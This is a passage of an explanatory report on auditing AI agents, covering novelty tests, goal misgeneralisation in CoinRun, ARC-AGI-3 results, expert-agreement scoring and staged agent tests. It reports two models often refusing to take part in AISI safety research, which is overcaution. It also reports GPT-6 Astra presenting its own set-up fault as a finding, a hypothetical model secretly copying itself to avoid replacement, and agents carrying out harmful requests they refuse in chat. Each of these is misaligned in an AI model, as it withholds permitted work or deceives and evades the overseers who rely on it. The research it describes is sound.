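Britain was at an earlier stage. Jones Day's *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026) describes a pilot scheme for commercial services without a safety driver, with guidance published on 31 March 2026. An operator needs several approvals, including one for the vehicle and a special order permitting its use. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026), the wider licensing regime under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 still depended on secondary legislation.

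Germany comes closest to the staged proposals. Under the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), as amended in May 2026, the federal motor authority first approves the vehicle, and another authority then approves the area where it will operate. One area permit can cover several identical vehicles. The manufacturer must get any later change to the vehicle approved before using it. The federal authority can suspend its approval while it investigates a suspected fault, and must withdraw it if, for example, the vehicle no longer meets the conditions because of an unapproved change.

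Germany was still working out how to conduct the practical examination. The Berlin trial tested a method for the area permit with a research car called Edgar. All About Industries' *Autonomous driving testing methodology trialed under real traffic conditions* (2026) reports that Edgar drove the route safely three times while three inspection teams assessed it independently. The permit was fictitious, and Edgar could not have obtained a real one because it lacked the required remote supervision system. A safety driver stood in for the remote supervisor, so the trial provided no evidence about that part of the fallback.

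Under the German regulation, a manufacturer seeking approval for a vehicle must supply evidence that the vehicle can safely handle environmental conditions that may occur in its operating area but that testers cannot reproduce. This covers only conditions that someone has thought of. When the second authority decides whether the operating area is suitable, it must disregard unforeseeable circumstances, such as those caused by force majeure. The operator must instead show that a human supervisor can switch off the automated driving at any time and can approve manoeuvres. That safeguard is useful only if the vehicle or the supervisor detects the problem in time.

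## Experiments that change an agent's world without warning

Researchers can reset an agent and test it again with another unexpected change. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) built a research programme around such tests, called Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON). It funded some teams to build agents for a known world, such as a board game, and others to change that world. The builders knew that a change would come, but not what it would be or when.

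One of the test worlds was Monopoly. *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) describes trials of 100 games in which the paper's agent played against three simple programmed opponents. In one of the 100 games, the evaluators changed something, such as the rent on a property with a hotel or the order of properties on the board, and the change lasted until the end of the trial. In a later evaluation, described in *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023), the agents' builders also kept their methods from the evaluators, so the evaluators couldn't choose changes to suit a particular agent.

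### Noticing a change and coping with it

The evaluators used three main measures. Performance before the change is the share of games the agent wins under the familiar rules. Detection is the share of trials in which the agent reports a change after it happens, without an earlier false alarm. Performance after the change is the agent's new win rate divided by a fixed baseline win rate.

The condition about false alarms matters because an agent that reported a change in every game would never miss one. Suppose an agent reports the change in 14 of 25 trials, but in two of them it had already reported a change before the rules changed. Those two trials don't count, so its detection score is 12/25, or 48%.

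Thai and colleagues give 65% as the baseline win rate. For one group of changes, their agent won 86% of its games before the change and 79.2% after it. Its score, which is its win rate divided by the baseline, fell from 132% to 122%. A reader who saw only the second score would know that the agent still beat the baseline but not that it had become worse. Because the baseline comes from the unaltered game, a change that makes the game easier also raises the score of an agent that hasn't adapted.

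### Monopoly with altered rules

The 2021 evaluation used three types of change. Class changes introduced new kinds of object or action, attribute changes altered quantities such as rents and mortgage rates, and representation changes moved properties around the board or between colour sets. The evaluators graded each as easy, medium or hard. Before any change, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues' agent won 76.5% of its games.

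| Change | Difficulty | Trials in which the agent detected it | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Easy | 40% | 71.1% |
| Class | Medium | 47% | 64.9% |
| Class | Hard | 48% | 28.9% |
| Attribute | Easy | 90% | 70.5% |
| Attribute | Medium | 90% | 94.4% |
| Attribute | Hard | 75% | 61.5% |
| Representation | Easy | 52% | 75.0% |
| Representation | Medium | 32% | 78.1% |
| Representation | Hard | 32% | 81.6% |

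The agent missed 68% of the hard representation changes and still won more games than before. It detected hard class changes more often, yet its win rate fell almost to 25%, the rate expected for each of four equal players. Its best competitor detected only 24% of the hard class changes but won 43% of the games that followed. An auditor therefore can't infer from how well an agent detects changes whether it will cope with them.

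The agent handled attribute changes well because its builders had prepared it for them, although they had not been told which rent would change. It stored an expected value for each rent, price and dice probability, compared these with what happened, and put the corrected values into the formula it used to rate its next move. This scheme suited new classes of object less well. Nobody outside the evaluation team could investigate why the agent's performance collapsed on hard class changes, because the evaluators kept the changes secret for later tests.

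The agent that Thai and colleagues built could also reason about why its expectations had failed. In their example, a player with $500 pays what should be a $50 fine to leave jail and is left with $477 instead of $450. The agent tries every fine from $1 to $500, discards those that wouldn't leave $477, and concludes that the fine is now $23.

This agent faced more than 60 changes in at least 600 tournaments of 100 games each. Some changes gave players new actions, some created new dealings between players, such as loans, and some altered how properties related to one another. The difficulty grades now had clearer meanings, and Thai and colleagues explain them for new actions. An easy action was available to the agent at once, a medium action was one the agent could learn about by watching other players, and a hard action was possible only in special circumstances that the agent might have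 to seek out. The agent detected every new action and every new dealing, with no false alarms.

The agent missed 20% of the hard changes in how properties related. One such change might require a player to build on all the green properties at the same time. The green set is expensive, and an agent that never completes it will never see the new rule applied. Being more alert would not help, because nothing the agent observes has changed. Missing the change does no harm until the agent buys the last green property. An insurer's agent would be in the same position if a court changed the law on thatched roofs and nobody with a thatched roof made a claim.

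Thai and colleagues also ran the agent with its novelty-handling component switched off. It then won 76% of games with new actions, compared with 83% with the component on, and 73% of games with new dealings, compared with 90%. Much of its success after a change therefore came from already playing Monopoly well.

### The same change in different tasks

A change that an agent handles in one task may make it fail in another. *NovPhy* (Gamage, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) tested for this in a version of Angry Birds, a video game in which a player fires birds from a slingshot to destroy pigs. It used all 40 combinations of eight changes and five kinds of physical task, such as rolling an object into a pig or dropping one on it. In each trial, an agent played between one and 40 normal levels and then 40 altered ones. The altered levels had no solution that avoided the change.

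Forty-seven people, none of them experienced players, also took part. They correctly detected the change in 96% of trials, usually on the first altered level. The best detector among the agents, a hand-programmed one called Datalab, did so in about 45% of trials and needed around eight levels. It looked for a shift in how often it passed levels, so it usually had to fail repeatedly before it could detect a change.

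The researchers told the learned agents when the change arrived and measured only how well they performed afterwards. When a pig or block had a new colour, the best agents passed about 80% of the later levels, against 95% for people. When wooden balls became magnetic, the best agent passed 75% and people 69%, although the agent had 40 altered levels to learn from and each person had four. When the slingshot moved to the right-hand side of the screen, people passed 97% of levels and no agent passed any. When gravity was reversed, people passed 92% and the best agent, which fired at random, passed 3%.

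The last two results arose because the agents that adapted best still planned the bird's flight with a supplied tool, which assumed normal gravity and a slingshot on the left. The learned part of the agent couldn't correct mistakes in this fixed tool. A claims agent that relies on a fixed payment calculator could fail in the same way, however good its language model is.

Testing each change with each type of task also showed that success varied widely between tasks. Across all eight changes, one of the best agents passed an average of 59% of the later levels that involved rolling but only 11% of those that required several forces. An auditor who had tested the changes only in rolling tasks would have greatly overestimated the agent's ability.

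### How long recovery takes

*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) sets out a protocol with four phases: train the agent in the original world, insert the change and record the immediate effect, let the agent adapt, and test it again. The protocol measures success before and after the change, the immediate drop, the time the agent needs to recover, and how efficiently it works after recovering.

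The agents gathered materials in a simple grid world to make a pogo stick. Two of them learned entirely by trial and reward, and trained for four million steps beforehand. The other two were hybrids, which followed a plan and began to learn only when a planned action failed. All four succeeded every time in the original world.

In one altered world, a fence surrounded the trees, and the agent had to break it to reach the wood. The pure learners' success rates fell to zero, and they needed between 700,000 and 855,000 steps to recover. The hybrids' success rates fell by about 40 percentage points and recovered in under 70,000 steps, because the hybrids had to relearn only the part of the plan that had failed. When the crafting table caught fire, all four agents' success rates fell to zero, and the simpler pure learner recovered in about half the time the hybrids took. After recovery, success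 rates in every altered world were between 92% and 100%.

Those final scores are little use to someone who needs the first decision to be right, because a claims agent will not get 70,000 attempts at the case of the bankrupt lock maker. The immediate drop is better evidence of how well an agent judges a single unfamiliar case. Recovery matters when a change persists, as with a new form of fraud.

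Goel and colleagues also include a helpful change, a chest that contains all the ingredients for the pogo stick. The hybrids never used it, because their plan still worked and they look for alternatives only after a failure. Goel and colleagues therefore don't count the chest as a novelty for the hybrids. I would still count the missed chest against the hybrids in an audit, since an agent that explores only after failing will miss dangers that haven't yet caused a failure, as well as better options.

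### Estimating how hard a change is

The Monopoly results show how much an average depends on the mix of changes. The 2021 agent detected about 85% of attribute changes and 39% of representation changes, taking a simple average over the three difficulty grades. Its overall score could have been either figure if evaluators had tested only that type of change. The evaluators couldn't rely on their own difficulty labels either, since the agent detected "hard" class changes slightly more often than "easy" ones. To compare two agents, or the same agent in two different years, an auditor needs a measure of the changes' difficulty that doesn't depend on how the agents performed.

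Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, propose estimating difficulty from how far the winning moves have shifted. They took 100 levels of an Angry Birds clone, with and without each change, and let 50 random agents play them to collect sequences of actions that happened to win. For two winning sequences of n actions, the distance is

(|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / (n × the largest possible difference between two actions).

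The method pairs each old solution with the nearest new one, measures the distance between them as a fraction of the largest possible difference, and adds a penalty if the change has removed solutions. For example, if a level once needed a shot at 30 degrees and now needs one at 60, and two shots can differ by at most 90, the distance is one third. Nikonova and colleagues called a change easy if its score was zero or less, medium if it was up to 0.3, and hard above that.

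They then tested existing agents on more than 1,000 levels for each of twelve changes. On average, the agents passed 39% of levels with easy changes, 39% with medium ones and 22% with hard ones. Nikonova and colleagues report that the method misclassified only two changes, but two that it rated medium reduced the pass rate by 17 and 19 percentage points, while two that it rated hard reduced it by only 10 and 13. The correlation between estimated difficulty and the change in pass rate is about −0.7 over all twelve changes, but only about −0.26 without the two most extreme ones. The estimate is apparently useful for identifying a very hard change but not for ranking ordinary ones.

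It also measures only how much the solution has changed, not how hard it is to discover that a new one is needed. The Monopoly rule about the green set is simple to obey once a player knows it. An auditor could instead measure difficulty by trying each change on experienced claims handlers and recording how many notice it and how many cope. However, a change that is easy for people may be hard for a machine, as the relocated slingshot was.

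### The agent that ran past the coin

The changes so far have tested whether an agent keeps its skill, but a change can also reveal what the agent was using the skill for. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with new levels. A program generates an unlimited number of levels with varied obstacles and difficulty. The agent always starts at the far left, the coin is always at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward.

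When researchers later moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it, as the opening section described. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skill in the new situation, but its behaviour serves a different aim from the one its trainers intended. "Aim" here means a pattern in the agent's behaviour, not necessarily anything like a human intention.

Ordinary test scores could not have revealed this, however many new levels the testers generated, because the coin was always at the far right. In such levels, an agent that seeks coins and an agent that seeks the end of the level make the same moves and earn the same reward, so testers could distinguish the two only by changing the coin's position.

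Even when a test moves the coin, an agent's success rate can wrongly suggest that it is seeking the coin, if clumsily. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end, then tested with the coin placed at random. The agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because a coin often lies on the way. The researchers thought the small advantage might come from better avoidance of hazards, and when they watched the agent, it did not seek out the coin.

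*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* separates runs in which the agent dies or gets stuck from runs in which it reaches the end of the level without the coin. The first is a failure of capability and the second of propensity, which affects what an auditor should recommend. More practice at jumping would help an agent that falls into lava, but an agent that runs past the coin would only get better at reaching the end without it.

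The same paper reports that agents became less likely to ignore the coin as developers placed it at random in more of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of the level went on to find coins anywhere in it. Like the pilots who had varied practice, these agents could handle more variation than they had trained on.

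But the developers knew to scatter the coins only because they already suspected that position was the misleading cue. In the claims agent's training files, the misleading cue might be the length of the customer's letter, the day of the week or the fraud team's template, and an auditor would need to vary each one in a separate test.

### Unfamiliar games in 2026

The most prominent recent test, the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), puts the agent in entirely unfamiliar worlds instead of changing a familiar one. It presents games on a grid of coloured cells, with no instructions and no stated goal. The agent has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and win. Each game has several levels, and the later ones require the agent to combine what it learned in the earlier ones.

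The designers tried to make the games novel by avoiding resemblances to existing video games and excluding words, numbers and cultural symbols. They also compared the games with each other. If one program could solve two games and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Twenty-five games are public, and the other 110 are private and deliberately use different mechanics.

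Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only the games that at least two people finished. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all.

An agent scores higher if it completes a level in fewer actions. If a strong human player needs 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. When the test appeared in March 2026, the best of the four leading models listed scored 0.5%.

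The results were very different by December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest ones, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the September figures for an earlier model.

| Model | Standard set-up | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

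In September, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it reduced each unfamiliar game to a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. The Monopoly agents also worked with rules, but used categories their builders had supplied. GPT-6 Astra's result is much stronger evidence that a learned agent can work out an unfamiliar system, because the model produced the categories itself.

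The two columns differ in the harness, the software that surrounds the model and controls what it can remember. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect in GPT-5.6, and NVIDIA (2026) reports that its own agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes Astra's near-perfect result to the harness. An audit should treat the model and its harness together as the agent, because together they produce the decisions. A result from one harness is therefore weak evidence of how the same model will behave in another, and an insurer should have the claims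 agent tested with the memory it will have at work.

Some of the early difficulty may have had little to do with judgement. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote five of the public games as text, keeping the logic as close to the originals as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of all five. The comparison is loose, because the official test used different games and the text versions didn't score efficiency, but it suggests that the grids tested perception and spatial reasoning as well as the ability to discover rules.

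Tests also become less novel over time. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that developers' training had come to cover its two earlier tests densely, whether by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites a run in which Gemini 3 used the tests' usual code for colours although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test. The public games in the new test have the same problem. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect results on all 25, but warns that two of the models it used came out after the games and may have been trained on them.

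The private games are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra's scores come from 55 of them that the foundation uses to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks. It guards another 55 more closely for its competition, which Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.6%. The foundation plans a successor test for early 2027.

Unlike the Monopoly trials, an ARC-AGI-3 score doesn't show whether an agent would notice a change in the middle of routine work, because an agent starting one of these games has good reason to expect the unfamiliar. The games also signal when the agent has completed a level, and its mistakes only use up actions. The customer with the broken locks can't give the claims agent such a clear signal, and some of its mistakes would cost her money. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported both the model's perfect score and users'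 complaints about its failures.

### How many changes an auditor has sampled

Researchers design the changes in these experiments, so the results apply directly to those changes and to others only so far as they are similar. If the auditor draws the changes at random from a defined population, statistics can support a conclusion about that whole population, but the sample size is then the number of changes drawn, not the number of trials the agent completed.

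Each agent in the Angry Birds experiment played 1,600 trials, but those trials contained only eight changes. If the researchers had drawn the eight at random and an agent had handled them all perfectly, the result would support only the claim that the agent fails on fewer than about 31% of such changes. For the 55 private ARC-AGI-3 games, the corresponding limit is about 5%. Neither set was a random sample. Gamage and colleagues chose one change to represent each of eight categories, and a single studio made the ARC-AGI-3 games and discarded any that were too hard for its human testers.

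An insurer could define its own population of changes by having its auditor list every change of policy wording, relevant court ruling, new product and new type of fraud that a group of insurers had recorded over ten years, perhaps 2,000 in all. The auditor would draw 59 at random and introduce each one, unannounced, into the work of a fresh copy of the claims agent. If the agent handled all 59 well, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that it would mishandle fewer than 5% of the changes on the list. The result would cover an event such as a lock maker's bankruptcy only if one of those insurers had already recorded one.

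## Described dilemmas and staged situations for language-model agents

Researchers can change a game's rules and still score how well an agent plays, because the game has a winner. They can't score an agent's handling of the claim about the bankrupt lock maker that way, because the insurer has no earlier decision to compare it with, and two senior handlers might settle the claim differently, each for good reasons. An auditor who uses such cases has to decide what counts as a good response, and whether to ask the agent what it would do or put it in the situation and watch.

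### Marking a decision that has no reference answer

Medical schools faced this problem long before language-model auditors did. Their script concordance tests deliberately include cases on which specialists disagree. For each question, the test-taker reads a description of a patient, a suggested diagnosis or treatment, and a new piece of information, then rates from −2 to +2 how the information changes the suggestion's merits. A panel of specialists answers the same questions. The panel's most common answer earns one point, and every other answer earns a fraction of a point that depends on how many panel members chose it.

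Suppose the insurer wrote such a question about the lock claim. A handler is inclined to refuse the claim, then learns that the policy pays for a hotel when a burst pipe makes a home unusable. Of fifteen senior handlers, two say this makes refusal much less appropriate (−2), eight say somewhat less (−1), four say it makes no difference (0) and one says somewhat more (+1). A candidate would earn a full point for −1, half a point for 0, a quarter for −2 and an eighth for +1.

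The method lets an examiner use a case even when the experts disagree about it. But a candidate who answers 0 to everything would earn half a point on this case, twice as much as one who saw which way the information pointed but overstated its strength. The scoring also treats every disagreement on the panel as legitimate, although the four handlers who chose 0 may have been wrong. If all fifteen panel members share a mistaken assumption about an unfamiliar kind of loss, a candidate who avoids the mistake may earn nothing.

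DARPA's In the Moment programme, launched in 2022, used medical triage as its main example because experienced medics can disagree about whom to treat first. Its researchers examined how trusted human decision-makers differ, such as in how much weight they give to a casualty's own responsibility for the incident. They built algorithms that could match a particular person's tendencies, and studied whether people were more willing to delegate to a decision-maker that resembled them. This approach suits an organisation that already knows whose judgement it wants to reproduce. But two medics with opposite priorities would rate the same algorithm in opposite ways, and willingness to delegate measures trust rather than patient outcomes.

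An auditor can also mark the reasoning instead of the decision. In MoReBench, a 2025 test of moral reasoning in language models, experts list the points a good answer to each dilemma should raise or avoid. A list for the lock claim might include recognising that no heading applies, considering where the children will sleep that night, asking for the locksmith's invoice, and referring the question about the doors. An agent could raise all four and still refuse to pay for the hotel. A model can also write a good explanation of a decision it reached in some other way, and a mark for that explanation may not predict its next decision.

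Judging by outcomes requires choosing which outcome counts and then waiting for it, though it seems more objective. Tests of "research taste", meaning judgement about which research is worth doing, face these difficulties. *TastyBench* had models predict how quickly papers would gather citations, which it describes as probably a flawed proxy for a good choice of project. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the scientific literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026.

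Under that scheme, an excellent idea that nobody else pursued would score zero. To check for this, experts reviewed proposals without knowing who or what had written them. They rated the proposals that matched no human paper lowest, so originality probably doesn't explain the models' low scores. But this check relied on expert opinion, so the outcome measure did not remove the need for expert opinion.

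A single outcome also reflects luck. If the claims agent pays for the hotel and the customer turns out to have invented the story, the payment may still have been right on the evidence available that evening.

### How expert disagreement limits a score

Auditors often rely on expert opinion, so it matters how much experts agree. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured this agreement for AI safety research proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by a language model. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing it with one colleague.

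Before discussion, when a researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same research question, researchers from the other discussion pair shared that preference only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% when the researcher reported strong confidence after discussion, and 83% when that researcher's two scores also differed by at least two points. The 83% figure is based on only 18 comparisons.

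Baig and colleagues built their test from clear preferences of this kind, including comparisons between proposals for different questions. The test has 92 pairs, and they estimate that an experienced researcher would match the expert label on 77% of them. The best model, Fable 5, matched 60%, narrowly above chance. They could not distinguish any other model's score from chance.

The 77% affects how an auditor should read any score on this test. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert identifies it with probability a, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

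a² + (1 − a)².

If they agree 77% of the time, a is about 0.87. A perfect judge would therefore match the expert labels on only about 87% of pairs, because the other labels would be wrong. A model that scored 95% would have learned to predict these particular researchers, including their mistakes. With the original 53% agreement, a perfect judge would score about 62%, only twelve points above guessing.

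Only some real disagreements are errors of this sort. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and sorted the causes. In 32% of cases, a researcher had misread the proposal, both had found it confusing, or one did not know about relevant earlier work. In another 44%, they expected different experimental results or weighed qualities such as importance and novelty differently. Discussion can correct a misreading, but an auditor has no obvious grounds for calling a difference in priorities a mistake.

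The experts also worked quickly, with 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals before the discussion, or about six minutes each. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead derived the labels for SoundnessBench, a set of 1,099 real research proposals, from reviewers' assessments. They also had experts judge 327 of the proposals from the text alone. This is a fairer comparison with a model, which sees only the text, whereas a reviewer may know more.

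*TASTE* also doesn't measure the models very precisely. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on Fable 5's 60% is about ten points either way, and probably larger because some proposals appear in up to ten pairs. The same model scored 48% at low reasoning effort. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. When given examples of earlier judgements, the models often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked. A better score obtained that way would be evidence about the markers' habits rather than about research.

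Filtering for dependable labels also removes the cases that most need judgement. If the insurer kept only claims on which a senior handler was strongly confident and saw a wide gap between the options, the lock claim would probably be among the first removed. An auditor can keep such a claim by marking as wrong only the responses that nearly every expert rejects. Handlers who disagree about the doors may still agree that the claim should not be filed under theft. This test would detect bad judgement but would not rank the defensible decisions.

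### Whether answers predict conduct

Even a well-marked answer shows the auditor only how the agent responds to a description. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent will do, because answering a questionnaire differs from real work in its inputs, available actions, interaction and processing.

They illustrate the difference in inputs with a model that works inside an AI company. In a questionnaire, the model would read that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it can reach the file system, then answer whether it would secretly copy itself. At work, the same model would receive a jumble of lunch plans, a fire safety policy, office jokes and a cheerful email that mentions tomorrow's new version, and it would have to work out for itself that the email affected it. Similarly, a written dilemma about the lock claim would probably state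 that no heading applies, while an agent working through the queue has to notice this.

A questionnaire usually offers a few ready-made actions and often makes their moral significance obvious. An agent builds its own course of action from small steps that may each look harmless, such as opening a file, changing a category and sending a letter. It responds to the result of each step, so an early mistake can affect everything that follows. Its harness may also prompt it to plan, supply it with memories and keep it working towards a long-term goal, while a model answering a questionnaire usually has none of these.

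The most direct evidence they cite comes from comparing how the same models behave in conversation and as agents. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out when a harness let them act, and Kumar and colleagues found much the same for agents that use a web browser. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a model that had learned to misbehave, it behaved well in conversational tests but not in tasks that required it to act.

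Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's other evidence is weaker. They cite one model that scored 27.3% on questions about dates and times with tools, while a similar model without tools scored 3.9%. They also cite a puzzle on which a planning harness raised the success rate from about 7% to as much as 74%. These results show that a harness changes what a model can do, but the argument is about what it tends to do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also point out that a single answer is unreliable because trivial rewording can change it, but rewording can change an agent's conduct too.

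Even the refusal experiments don't directly test the claim, because a model that refuses a request in conversation is acting, not predicting how it would act elsewhere. The direct test would be to describe a set of dilemmas to a model, stage the same dilemmas for an agent built on it, and compare the results. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary and the question is still open.

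The insurer could run that comparison. Its auditor might describe 60 unusual claims to the agent, then add the same claims to the work queues of fresh copies without telling them. If the agent answered 55 well in writing and the copies handled 53 of those 55 well in the queue, written claims would be a cheap and useful substitute for staged ones, at least for that model in that harness. If the copies handled only 30 of the 55 well, the auditor should stop relying on the written answers.

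Bad answers to written dilemmas are probably more informative than good ones. If an agent would file the lock claim under theft even after reading a clear statement that no heading applies, it is unlikely to do better when it has to notice this on its own. An agent that answers well has passed only the easier version of the task. Written dilemmas can therefore help an auditor reject an agent early, but they can't justify approving one.

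Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young say that anyone who relies on such a test should validate it on agents with known faults. For the claims agent, a developer could deliberately train a version that closes files regardless of the consequences. If the auditor's test did not catch that version, a pass by the real agent would mean little. They recommend using many faulty agents, some with deliberately trained faults and some with faults that arose naturally, and varying the harness and the situation.

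### Measuring agents at work

Staged tests replace the description with files, tools and people, usually simulated ones, and let the agent act. An auditor should check whether an agent handles the same ordinary case the same way twice before testing how well it handles a strange one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested this consistency in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24, such as wrong reference answers and ambiguous instructions.

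One of the twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues define is consistency of outcome. They run each task five times, take the share of successes p, and calculate (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1, because the formula measures how consistent the agent is rather than how good it is. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three give 0.04. Other measures compare the order of the agent's actions and its costs from run to run.

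Robustness is the agent's success rate after a change divided by its success rate before it, capped at 1. For predictability, the agent states its confidence c after finishing each task, and the testers record y as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is one minus the average of (c − y)². If the agent is 90% confident, the squared error for that task is 0.01 when it succeeds and 0.81 when it fails.

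| Property | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Low in all models; smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones |
| Robustness to faults | Made tools fail at random, with a probability of 20% | Close to the maximum for most models |
| Robustness to new formats | Changed names and data formats in the tools | Close to the maximum for most models |
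| Robustness to rewording | Paraphrased each instruction five ways | Varied widely; the latest models were modestly better |
| Predictability | Asked the agent for its confidence after each task | Average confidence became more accurate, but confidence separated successes from failures better only in customer service |

Over the two years, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on the others. Rabanser and colleagues scored breaches of safety rules separately so that averaging would not obscure rare, serious ones. The newest models broke the rules much less often than older ones. The most common breach was a wrong charge or refund.

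These tests change the conditions of a task but keep its solution, so they provide little evidence about cases that need a new solution. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one harness for each benchmark and relied on a language model to judge breaches. But the inconsistency matters for unfamiliar cases too. If the claims agent would handle the lock claim properly in three runs out of five, an auditor who tried it once would have a 60% chance of recording a success. The auditor should run each invented claim several times and count those runs as one case.

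The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, much of which involves judgement. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders listed what they would require of an employee and counted how many requirements each model met. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They count this as a failure because Epoch could hand over a task only if a model met every requirement.

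Partial credit can mislead. In one example, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader using a list of requirements might give credit for a working experiment, complete data and a clear report, even though the main conclusion came from a fault in the set-up. Hong and colleagues found that models generally did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on open-ended ones.

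In November, Epoch tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, including the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high place in the index therefore did not show that a model was ready to do this work unaided. The result comes from one organisation's tasks, and another firm's might be easier or harder, but it still gives the insurer a good reason to test candidate models on its own claims instead of buying the one with the best published scores.

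Freelance work provides a broader sample. For the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same project. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, whereas the best agent at the index's launch did so on 2.5%. The newer models also had better harnesses, so the rise isn't due to the models alone. Comparing an agent's work with a professional's doesn't require a single correct answer, since a client can accept two different designs, but it does require a professional to have done the job first.

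### Scenarios that a machine writes

Staged situations take time to build by hand, so auditors increasingly use one language model to invent a scenario and play the customers and tools, and another to grade what the tested agent does. A person may supply only a one-sentence instruction, such as "find out whether this agent will bend a rule to close a file". The first model can adapt each message to the agent's last action.

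Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, asked 71 people to look for harmful behaviour in shopping assistants, both with and without AI support. The AI suggested scenarios, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. With this support, the average share of attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individual auditors tried a wider range of approaches. But the suggestions influenced and sometimes narrowed what auditors tried next, and auditors often accepted the AI's assessments and draft reports with little change. Because their independent judgement was supposed to be a safeguard, a future audit should have reviewers check some of the records without seeing the AI's verdict.

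A machine can mark far more records than people can. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) improved machine marking by giving a language model a memory of past cases and the reasoning behind their verdicts. To mark a new record, the system finds the most similar old ones and shows them to the model. It reached 96.1% accuracy on an existing set of labelled records. This approach is well suited to familiar kinds of misconduct, but in an unprecedented case the most similar old records may be the wrong precedents, and the marker could repeat the agent's own mistake of treating a new situation as the nearest familiar one.

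Luo and colleagues also built a collection of 2,293 records and labelled ambiguous cases by both a strict and a lenient standard. An auditor who reports a pass rate should say which standard the marker used, since the same conduct can pass one and fail the other. Language models tend to favour their own output when marking, so an insurer should not use the model behind its claims agent to mark that agent's decisions.

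Recent results from staged tests of AI agents are mixed:

- **Research sabotage.** UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tests models as research assistants in a simulated AI company, where they could weaken safeguards or plant subtle bugs. Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage by any of four leading models. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety research.
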